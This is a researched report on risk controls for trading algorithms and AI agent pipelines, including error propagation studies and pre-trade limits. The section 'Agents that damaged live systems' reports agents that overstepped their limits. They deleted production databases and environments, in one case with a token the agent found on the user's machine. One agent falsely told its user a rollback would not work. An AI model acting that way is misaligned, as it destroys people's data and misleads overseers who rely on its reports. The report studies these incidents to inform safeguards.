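The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, contains the EU's main rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The UK carried them over into its own law. Under Article 5, a firm must have established methods for developing and testing its algorithms, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each release or substantial update. The firm must also record every material change, who made it and who approved it. Article 6 requires the firm to test its algorithms against the systems of the exchange or other trading venue to confirm that they work together.

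Most of the remaining testing must take place in an environment separate from the live one (Article 7). Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses (Article 8). A firm can use these limits to release a new algorithm in stages, first letting it trade a few stocks on one exchange and widening the limits later. Article 9 requires an annual review, with a report that internal audit checks and senior management approves. Article 10 requires that review to include a test of the firm's systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

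A retest after the 2005 change would probably have exposed Power Peg's missing counter, and enforced position limits would have cut the loss. Other parts of RTS 6 would have helped Knight less. Article 11 requires a designated person to review a material change before it goes live, but Knight's plan was sound and the mistake happened while a technician was carrying it out. Annual reviews can also be shallow. The year before the failure, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering that the router might malfunction.

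Testing each system separately can miss faults in how they work together. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one by one but had never tested the flow of a trade across them. It said this test could have identified gaps in the controls and shown how an erroneous trade would move through the systems to an exchange. The $444 billion basket order was an erroneous trade of this kind, and Citigroup had already had a smaller problem in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. Citigroup's algorithm did not check for the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so the exchange rejected both orders. The monitoring system could not show that the two orders belonged together. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and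 sent the first, for 2 million shares, without the matching sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

A companion EU regulation, RTS 7, requires exchanges to provide their members with a testing environment. Under the article reproduced in Better Regulation's *Testing the members' algorithms to avoid disorderly trading conditions*, exchanges must also make members certify that they have tested each algorithm and explain how. The exchange can then hold the member responsible if the algorithm fails, but it cannot tell from the certificate how good the test was.

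The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in 2014. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading venues. They must have a programme for reviewing how they develop and test their systems, and must run periodic stress tests. They must also report material changes to the SEC every quarter, tell it promptly about significant failures, and commission an annual review from people who did not build the systems. Regulation SCI would have applied to Nasdaq's mishandling of the Facebook debut but not to Knight's router, because it does not cover ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed extending it to some of the largest brokers in 2023, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

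### Changing an agent without deploying code

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its system prompt (the standing instructions that its operator writes) and the descriptions of what each tool is for. An operator can change any of these without deploying code, so a release process that covers only code would miss the change. In the pipeline that handles the pension fund's missing zero, suppose the description of one tool reads "prepares a correction for a person to review", and somebody shortens it to "corrects an instruction". The agent may start using the tool on cases that it used to leave for the exceptions desk.

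ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, already takes a wider view of what counts as a change. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. The list is for trading algorithms, but most items have a close counterpart in an agent pipeline.

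| Change listed by ESMA | Counterpart in an agent pipeline |
|---|---|
| Altering how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity | Editing the system prompt |
| Using the algorithm for new instruments, venues or asset classes | Giving the agent a new type of case |
| Changing risk thresholds or alerts | Changing which actions need a person's approval |
| Replacing a third-party provider or data feed | Moving to another vendor's model or a new version |
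| Retraining a machine-learning component | Further training of the model on the firm's own cases |

ESMA also warned that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Prompts seem especially prone to this because people tend to edit them a line at a time, often to fix the latest complaint. Adding a human checkpoint would not exempt a trading agent from these rules, because ESMA considers a trade algorithmic if software chose the order's price or quantity, even when a trader has to approve it.

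Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 show how hard it can be to detect the effects of such changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning its model did, because some users were waiting too long for answers. The Decoder reports that results in internal tests had been only slightly worse on most tasks, but users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A separate update on 26 March contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic had found no problem with this instruction in weeks of internal testing, but quality dropped by 3% in broader tests after its release, and the company removed it on 20 April.

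Anthropic wrote that it at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. Each wrong answer did far less harm than a minute of Knight's faulty trading, but the first change stayed in place for 34 days. Companies that built their own agents on Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. That is a reason for a bank to call a fixed model version directly, with a prompt it controls, instead of relying on a vendor's finished agent.

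Data can have the same effect as new code. Willison quotes Google's account of its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, which began when a policy record with blank fields was added to a database. The record spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that read it in every region. The faulty code was already on the servers, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually.

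Faults like this can stay hidden for a long time. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a Microsoft bug that was on live servers for more than three months before a certain type of load triggered it in November 2026. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with that outage. Any count of agents' failures should be weighed against the many that people cause.

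### Agents that damaged live systems

Agents now start a large share of software changes. Vercel, a web hosting company, said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that this total includes previews, which the public never sees. It also cites data from 22,000 developers in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and a survey in which 78% of engineering leaders reported more live incidents traceable to AI-written code, even though 94% rated such code better than human code at the time of review. Neither the data nor the survey follows individual changes from review to failure, so the link between less review and more incidents is plausible but unproven.

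In most of the best-documented failures, an agent had access to a live system that it did not need. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's live database during what was supposed to be development work. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive said this "should never be possible". The company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now documents that the agent's sessions connect to the development database. Article 7 of RTS 6 had for years required trading firms to keep a similar separation.

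PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar failure in late April 2026. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that an agent working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system, had a problem with its login details. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

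PocketOS rented its database from the hosting company Railway, which has explained how one command could do so much damage (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. It also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to deletion commands from software, and delayed the deletion of backups. In terms of the exposure bound, a customer who notices a mistaken deletion within 48 hours now loses no data.

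Amazon disputes how much its agent, Kiro, contributed to a service interruption in December 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* cites reports that engineers let Kiro change a cost-reporting service in mainland China, and that it deleted and recreated part of the working environment, interrupting the service for about 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured role that gave someone the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can only delete what its permissions allow. The Decoder adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems.

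In another Amazon incident, a person stood between the agent and the system. After a series of failures on its retail website in March 2026, the company said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an early internal document had blamed "GenAI-assisted changes" for a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the phrase before staff met to discuss them. A senior executive wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers using AI. Much like Power Peg, the outdated wiki page was something old that nobody had removed and that a new system then used.

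Replit and Railway mainly changed what an agent's commands could reach and how soon they took effect, while Amazon added a human reviewer. Citigroup's record with second approvers suggests that the first approach is more reliable, but none of the companies has published figures showing whether its changes worked. Other operators may not have made similar changes. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

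Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, and readers can learn little from a count of failures about how often agents fail without also knowing how many tasks they completed safely.

### Testing when answers vary

An agent may give different answers to the same case, so one successful test is much weaker evidence that it handles the case correctly than it would be for conventional software. If an agent makes a particular mistake in one run out of 50, a single test has a 98% chance of missing it.

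Repeated test runs can put an upper limit on an agent's error rate. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of thumb that after *n* runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. About 150 clean runs are enough to rule out an error rate of 2%. A bank that processes thousands of payments a day might reasonably want to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs.

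Comparing two versions takes many runs as well. Suppose a new prompt lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 87%. With 200 runs of each version, chance alone would often produce a difference of three percentage points in either direction. A tester would need about 1,800 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Even a careful test can therefore miss a drop of this size, which may partly explain why Anthropic's tests missed its 3% drop.

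A staged release can test the new version on more cases while limiting the risk. If a pipeline handles 10,000 cases a day and the operator sends 1% of them to the new version, detecting the same drop would take about ten days. The new version would make about three extra mistakes a day, compared with 300 a day after a full release. But somebody has to work out which answers were wrong, and for a paragraph about a missing zero, that may mean looking up the original order.

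These calculations also hold only if the test cases resemble the live ones. Knight could have run millions of ordinary orders through its router without discovering that Power Peg was broken, because only a flagged order sent to a server with the old code would have triggered it. Pipelines also have the problem that the PRA identified at Citigroup. If each of five agents may be running its old or new version during a release, there are 32 possible combinations, and testing the agents one at a time leaves most of those combinations untested.

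Some of the most important facts about an agent, such as what its permissions allow, do not vary from run to run. The PocketOS agent might have chosen a different solution on another day, but its token would still have allowed it to delete the live database. An operator can test the permissions once, by sending a destructive command from the agent's account in a copy of the live system, and again whenever they change. There may be few commands to test. In Somarouthu's team, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest.

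## How errors pass from model to model

An agent pipeline can do damage with a single mistake, whereas Knight's router repeated one kind of mistake about four million times. In a pipeline, one agent might misread a number, the next might use it in a calculation, and a third might write an explanation of the result. Each agent rewrites what it received, so the mistake may no longer look like one by the end. There is also no surge of activity to reveal it.

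### One false figure through four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Snowball* by planting false figures in a pipeline that analyses company accounts. A researcher agent extracts figures from companies' SEC filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer has no access to the filings.

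In one illustration, the researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing open could correct that in seconds. The analyst then calculates that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. To check this, a reader also needs the previous year's figure and has to redo the calculation. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and adds supply chain disruptions as a cause. The reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

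Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the researcher's stage, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Two checkers then examined the text at every stage. GPT-4o was told to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings, while a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text produced by | Caught by the model | Caught by the program | Caught by at least one |
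|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final report, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%), although at least one of them had caught each of those figures at an earlier stage. More than half of the model's decline came at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations. The reviewer's stage made little difference in either direction.

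The decline may overstate how much harder the errors become to detect, because later agents sometimes drop a false figure, leaving nothing for a checker to find. In a separate run with a different model and no checks between agents, about 39% of the false figures had disappeared by the final report. Singh and Pawar also give no false-alarm rate for the GPT-4o auditor, which could have scored well by flagging many correct figures too. But the order of the stages matters more than the exact percentages, and both checkers caught errors most often before any agent had used the false figures in calculations.

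A better auditor catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the same task to four other models at the researcher's stage, where the errors were easiest to see. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. These models caught 71–98% of the false percentages, many of which looked absurd, but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts. A cost figure that is 13% too high is well within what a large company might report, so an auditor cannot detect the error by reasoning alone.

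Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling and project that even the Qwen model would catch only 60–65% of the errors in the final report. They did not test this projection, which assumes that a strong model's performance would decline about as fast as GPT-4o's. A large model may also have memorized a famous company's accounts during training. That would not help it check a bank's private ledger or the pension fund's order, where 5,000 and 50,000 shares are equally plausible.

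### When the next agent has the evidence

Even an agent that has the original documents can abandon a correct answer when it receives another agent's message, so giving every agent the documents is not a complete remedy. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in which the receiving agent had all the evidence it needed to write database queries or answer questions about passages of text. The receiver first answered from the evidence alone, and the researchers selected the 2,667 items it got right in at least two of three attempts. When they added another agent's message, the receiver abandoned its correct answer in 297 cases (11.1%). The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and task.

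Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these reversals, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the specific wrong answer in the message. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models typically cited the right passage but still gave the other agent's answer.

Several simple precautions failed. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference, and neither did telling the receiver to put the evidence first. Having the receiver answer before it saw the message did not help either, although a similar precaution makes people less reliant on a machine's advice. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was helped most, but that requires someone to have already found the error.

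Correct messages are valuable, so hiding every message would not solve the problem. In three of the tasks, removing correct messages lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. When the receiver had its own evidence, the help and harm from messages nearly cancelled out across all items, and the average effect of −0.6 points was indistinguishable from zero. If the second agent already has the documents, an operator may do better to let it answer alone and have software compare the two answers.

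### A threshold for spreading errors

In some systems agents read one another's output over many rounds, and an error can come back to the agent that started it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way that epidemiologists model an infection:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted a particular false claim by round *t*, meaning that it states the claim or relies on it.
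- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, and 0 if it does not.
- β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round.
- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether by correcting it or by forgetting it.

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the agents that agent *i* reads passes the claim on. While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear. Each round then multiplies the list of probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA, where A is the matrix of all the aᵢⱼ and I is the identity matrix. The error grows early on if

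β × ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of A. It roughly measures how strongly the network's output feeds back into the network. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read each other, 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, because no agent's output returns to that agent.

By this test, an error could never grow in a one-way pipeline, yet Xie and colleagues measured the error in 92% of agents in a network they call "layered". Their appendix describes this network as a strictly one-way chain of five agents, which they ran for five rounds and repeated 20 times. With no loop, the left side of the inequality is zero, below the fitted δ of 0.005, so the threshold wrongly predicts that the error dies out.

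The threshold is at fault here because it describes the long run, whereas a pipeline may finish after a single pass. The full equation behind it does better. Suppose only the agent at the head of the chain holds the claim, and β and δ have the paper's fitted values of 0.92 and 0.005. After four more rounds, the equation puts average adoption at about 93%, close to the measured figure. The claim moves down the chain one link at a time, and hardly any agent drops it. It would fade eventually, but only after hundreds of rounds. For a single pass, the useful number is the chance that the claim survives every link, which for the fifth agent is 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

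Other details count against using the threshold to compare designs. Xie and colleagues tested a version of the chain in which each backward link had a 30% chance of being present. Any such link raises the spectral radius to at least 1, but the error reached 82% of agents, fewer than in the plain chain. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 in all four networks, so those with loops were too far above the threshold to test it. The "error" was a random codeword that agents had no evidence to contradict, so the experiment measured how faithfully they relay a string, not whether they believe a false figure. The researchers call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

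The researchers also ran a more realistic test on six widely used frameworks for building agent teams, planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. The notice reached every agent in five of the frameworks. In the sixth, a one-way chain, it reached 89% of agents on average. The teams included reviewer agents, but these did not reliably stop it. However, the researchers had put the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow, so an ordinary mistake might not spread as far.

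How far the notice spread depended heavily on where it entered. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a notice planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Operators can apply this result by checking most carefully the agent whose output is read by the most other agents.

### Error amplification by team structure

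*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, each with the same total computing budget. Its best-known result is that errors multiply 17.2 times in teams whose members do not communicate, but only 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. The paper's success rates look much less dramatic. The last column below is calculated from them.

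| Structure | Reported error amplification | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator, plus messages between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Discussion among equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| No communication | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues estimate the amplification figure from the text in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures create rather than an error rate. They put the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their average success rates imply. That ratio could not be 17.2, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and a team that failed every one would have a ratio of 1.87.

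*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If *n* agents each handle a separate part of a job, and one surviving mistake spoils the result, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. The main experiments used no more than four agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements, amplification was not significantly related to performance (p = 0.66).

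The table still supports a smaller claim, that teams did worse when each member worked alone and software joined the answers without anyone comparing them. Even when they work separately, agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

The averages also combine very different results from different tasks. A central coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Correcting a settlement instruction seems closer to the planning task, since nobody can draft the correction before working out what went wrong.

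Coordinators also caught some types of error better than others. They cut the rate of omitted necessary information from 15.8–25.2% for single agents to 8.3%, but cut the rate of numerical errors only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. The smaller improvement in numerical errors is less encouraging for a bank. None of the teams was a one-way chain, so these results don't show how much a coordinator would help a pipeline.

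### Errors that later agents correct

Some later agents improve on what they receive. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three models write on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and split each answer into individual claims. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Later models corrected or weakened 54.6% of the unsupported claims that the researchers followed from one model to the next, and made 7.3% worse.

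Each model in these chains could see the original question and every earlier answer, whereas the agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline saw only the latest text. That probably explains part of the difference, but the order of the models may also explain some. Jamshidi and colleagues' averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims in any position.

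Alongside the improvement, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and in 15.2% of cases the later model deleted a claim or "corrected" one that had been right. Deletions are a bigger problem in a settlement instruction, which must include the quantity, than in an article about the Roman Empire, which can still be useful without a doubtful sentence.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, recorded where errors began. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and gave its own answer, and a critic reviewed the result. On questions from standardised exams, GPT-4o was wrong as planner in 213 of 526 cases (40.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7.4%.

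Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, but this follows partly from how he assigns blame. He blames the planner for a wrong final answer unless a later agent made a correct answer wrong, so a critic that overlooks a mistake is never blamed. Under this rule, a bank would have blamed the contractor's employee for the Revlon payment, but not the two supervisors.

In the same data, later agents corrected many errors. When GPT-4o was the planner, only about 84 of the 526 final answers to the exam questions were wrong, so the executor and critic must have repaired at least 129 of the planner's 213 errors, or about 60%. In half of those runs, stronger models filled the later roles. For logic questions, the same calculation gives a minimum repair rate of only 16%.

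Whether another agent improves a pipeline depends on how often it repairs wrong work and how often it spoils correct work. If a share *e* of cases arrives wrong, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those and spoils a share *h* of the correct ones, then

share wrong afterwards = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h

If 40% of cases arrive wrong, and the agent repairs 60% of them and spoils 1% of the correct ones, 16.6% are wrong afterwards. If only 2% arrive wrong, as in a fairly accurate back office, and the agent repairs half of them and spoils 1% of the correct ones, 1.98% are wrong afterwards, which is almost no improvement. A spoiling rate of 1% is realistic, because the executors and critics in Barrak spoiled between 0.25% and 1.9% of answers. An agent without the original documents can repair very little, and may well add more errors than it removes.

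Barrak also tested structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed format that software checks. These gave higher accuracy than plain handoffs in 17 of 24 comparisons and lower accuracy in five. The largest gain was on programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6% in a pipeline with the same Claude Sonnet model in all three roles. A gain this large may come more from clearer prompts and answer formats than from agents catching each other's reasoning errors.

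Asking an agent to check its own work is less promising. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models made some of their answers worse when they revised them without outside feedback. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), agents were more likely to reject a false claim openly when the software presented it as coming from an outside source than when it presented the same words as the agent's own.

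Gong and colleagues found that labels made no difference, but they measured something different. They scored the final answer, while *The Self-Correction Illusion* counted only cases where the agent named the mistake and rejected it. Agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. In a bank, a silent correction like this would leave the wrong figure in the earlier record, where another process might use it, and nobody on the exceptions desk would learn that something had failed.

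### Whether newer models change the results

These studies used models of very different ages, and none of them tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

| Study | Models that ran the agents | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar, detection across stages | GPT-4o mini | 2024 |
| Barrak | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet (the paper names both 3.5 and 4), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024–2025 |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 |
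| Jamshidi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 2024–2026 |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and others | 2024–2026 |
| Xie and colleagues | Not named | Unknown |

Newer models make fewer mistakes to pass on. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as planners is one example. Gong and colleagues varied the model that sent the message and found that the receiver abandoned fewer correct answers as the sender's accuracy rose from 37% to 85%. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. For many jobs, one newer model given all the documents may therefore be a better choice than a pipeline.

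The next agent may still copy a strong model's mistake. All five receiving models tested by Gong and colleagues, including three from 2026, gave up correct answers on at least one set of tasks. Wrong messages from Kimi K2.6 had mixed effects. Kimi's messages contained about four times as much reasoning as GPT-4o mini's. On 69 difficult questions where Kimi's final answer was wrong, its reasoning often included the right answer, and the receiver's accuracy rose by 19 points. On 18 questions that the receiver could already answer, Kimi's wrong messages lowered the receiver's accuracy by 23 points.

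## Limits checked before an order or an action goes out

Checking an agent's reasoning is difficult, but a bank can refuse a payment above a set limit without knowing why the agent proposed it. US brokers have had to apply such limits to every electronic order since 2011. The software is fairly simple, but brokers have had more trouble choosing limits low enough to be effective and deciding who may lift them.

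### How the SEC ended unfiltered access

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so other investors have to trade through a broker. By 2010, some brokers let customers with fast trading systems send orders to exchanges under the broker's identification code. In the loosest arrangement, known as unfiltered or "naked" access, the orders bypassed the broker's systems and nobody checked them before they reached the exchange. Customers gained speed and could keep their strategies confidential. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about it until afterwards. Some brokers took customers' word that they had suitable controls.

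The SEC (2010) illustrated the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The exposure bound for Knight's router is calculated the same way. A pre-trade control on total order value keeps exposure below a chosen figure, however long people take to react.

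In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, and brokers had to comply by July 2011. The rule covers brokers' own trades as well as their customers' orders, so it already applied to Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it.

Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject any order that would take a customer past a credit threshold or the broker's own trading past a capital threshold. Both thresholds apply to the total across all markets. The systems must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, limit access to authorised people, and immediately report each completed trade to their surveillance staff. The SEC did not set numerical limits, because brokers for retail investors and for high-frequency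 traders need different ones.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the controls would be "policing itself". A broker can assign some regulatory checks by written contract to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible for the outcome. It cannot assign the credit, price and size limits.

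Article 15 of RTS 6 sets similar limits for European firms that trade by algorithm. They must block orders outside a set price range (a price collar), orders of unusually large value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. They must also count how often an algorithm has repeated the same strategy and automatically disable it after a set number of repeats, until a designated person turns it back on. This requirement is more specific than the SEC's test for duplicates, and it might well have stopped Power Peg.

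### One order through the tests

Suppose the pension fund's broker receives an order to buy 50,000 shares at up to $40 each, when the market price is $39.80, and is about to send it to an exchange as a single order. The limits in this table are examples, but US or European rules require each test.

| Test | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Not on the fund's restricted list | Not on the list | Pass |
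| Size | 100,000 shares | 50,000 shares | Pass |
| Value | $5 million | $2 million | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the market price | 0.5% above it | Pass |
| Duplicates | No identical order in the last 10 seconds | None | Pass |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | 12 a second | Pass |
| Credit | $10 million in total | $11 million in total | Reject |

One test can catch an error that another misses. In one of the SEC's examples of a typing error, someone enters an order for 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a value limit would treat them the same, but the price test would stop the mistaken one.

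The order in the table fails only because of what the fund has already done that day. It has bought $5 million of shares and has another $4 million of orders waiting at exchanges. The credit test is

completed trades + outstanding orders + new order ≤ credit threshold

and here the left side comes to $11 million. If the broker counted only completed trades, the total would be $7 million and the order would pass. Four more orders of about the same size would pass too, if the fund's software sent them before the exchange reported any new purchases. Should all the orders then go through, the fund would owe $19 million, nearly twice its threshold. This is why the SEC told brokers to measure exposure by the orders they send, and rejected a suggestion that they count only executions. Article 15 likewise requires firms to include every order in their calculations as soon as they send it.

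Counting every order in full can be too strict, because some strategies place many orders and expect only a few to execute. The SEC lets brokers count waiting orders at a discount, based on a model of how many will execute, if they keep checking the model's accuracy. If only a quarter of the fund's waiting orders usually execute, the $4 million counts as $1 million and the new order passes. The discount is least reliable in a falling market, when nearly all the waiting purchases could execute at once.

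A broker connected to several exchanges also has to keep each customer's combined orders within a single limit. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges. The broker can enforce a limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it cannot then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has spent nothing at another. Operators of agents have the same problem, since five agents with separate budgets of $1 million can spend $5 million between them. If the agents share a single budget, the software has to reserve the money when it approves each payment. Otherwise, two agents could pass the check before either payment appears in the total.

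### The last step before the exit

Orders must pass these controls immediately before they go to the exchange, because an earlier check cannot catch errors that later software introduces. Knight's 212 parent orders were legitimate, so a check as they entered the router would have found nothing wrong. The router then created the unwanted child orders. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) applies the same reasoning to trades that people negotiate face to face on an exchange floor. Manual checks are enough while the whole trade stays on paper, but once someone enters the order into an electronic system, it must pass automatic checks.

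Software that checks a child order this late has the order's size and price but may not have the parent order or the client's purpose. Firms therefore also need some earlier limits, such as the limit on a basket's total value that Citigroup's London desk lacked.

For an agent, the last step is usually the software that receives its tool calls, such as a payments gateway. Many operators also write limits into the agent's prompt, such as never to spend more than $500. This may reduce bad requests, but the agent can misread the instruction or add up its spending wrongly, so the gateway still has to enforce the limit.

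### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch had the right kinds of limits but set them far too high. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the broker allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock, 63 times its normal daily volume of about 79,000. Some trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 and imposed a $12.5 million penalty, then the largest under the rule.

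A legal blog post, SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, gives the sizes of two of the orders. In September 2012, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a trader sent the whole order for immediate execution and the price rose 4% in under two seconds. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%, also in under two seconds. Most orders in Merrill's institutional share business had limits of between 5 million and 25 million shares, so even the Qualys order was less than 8% of the bottom of that range.

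In both cases the customer apparently wanted to trade that many shares, only more slowly, so a strict limit on parent orders would have blocked legitimate business. A limit of 50,000 shares on each order sent to an exchange would have blocked the mistakes and probably not affected an algorithm that was splitting the order properly. How low a firm can set a limit without blocking legitimate orders can therefore depend on where it applies the limit.

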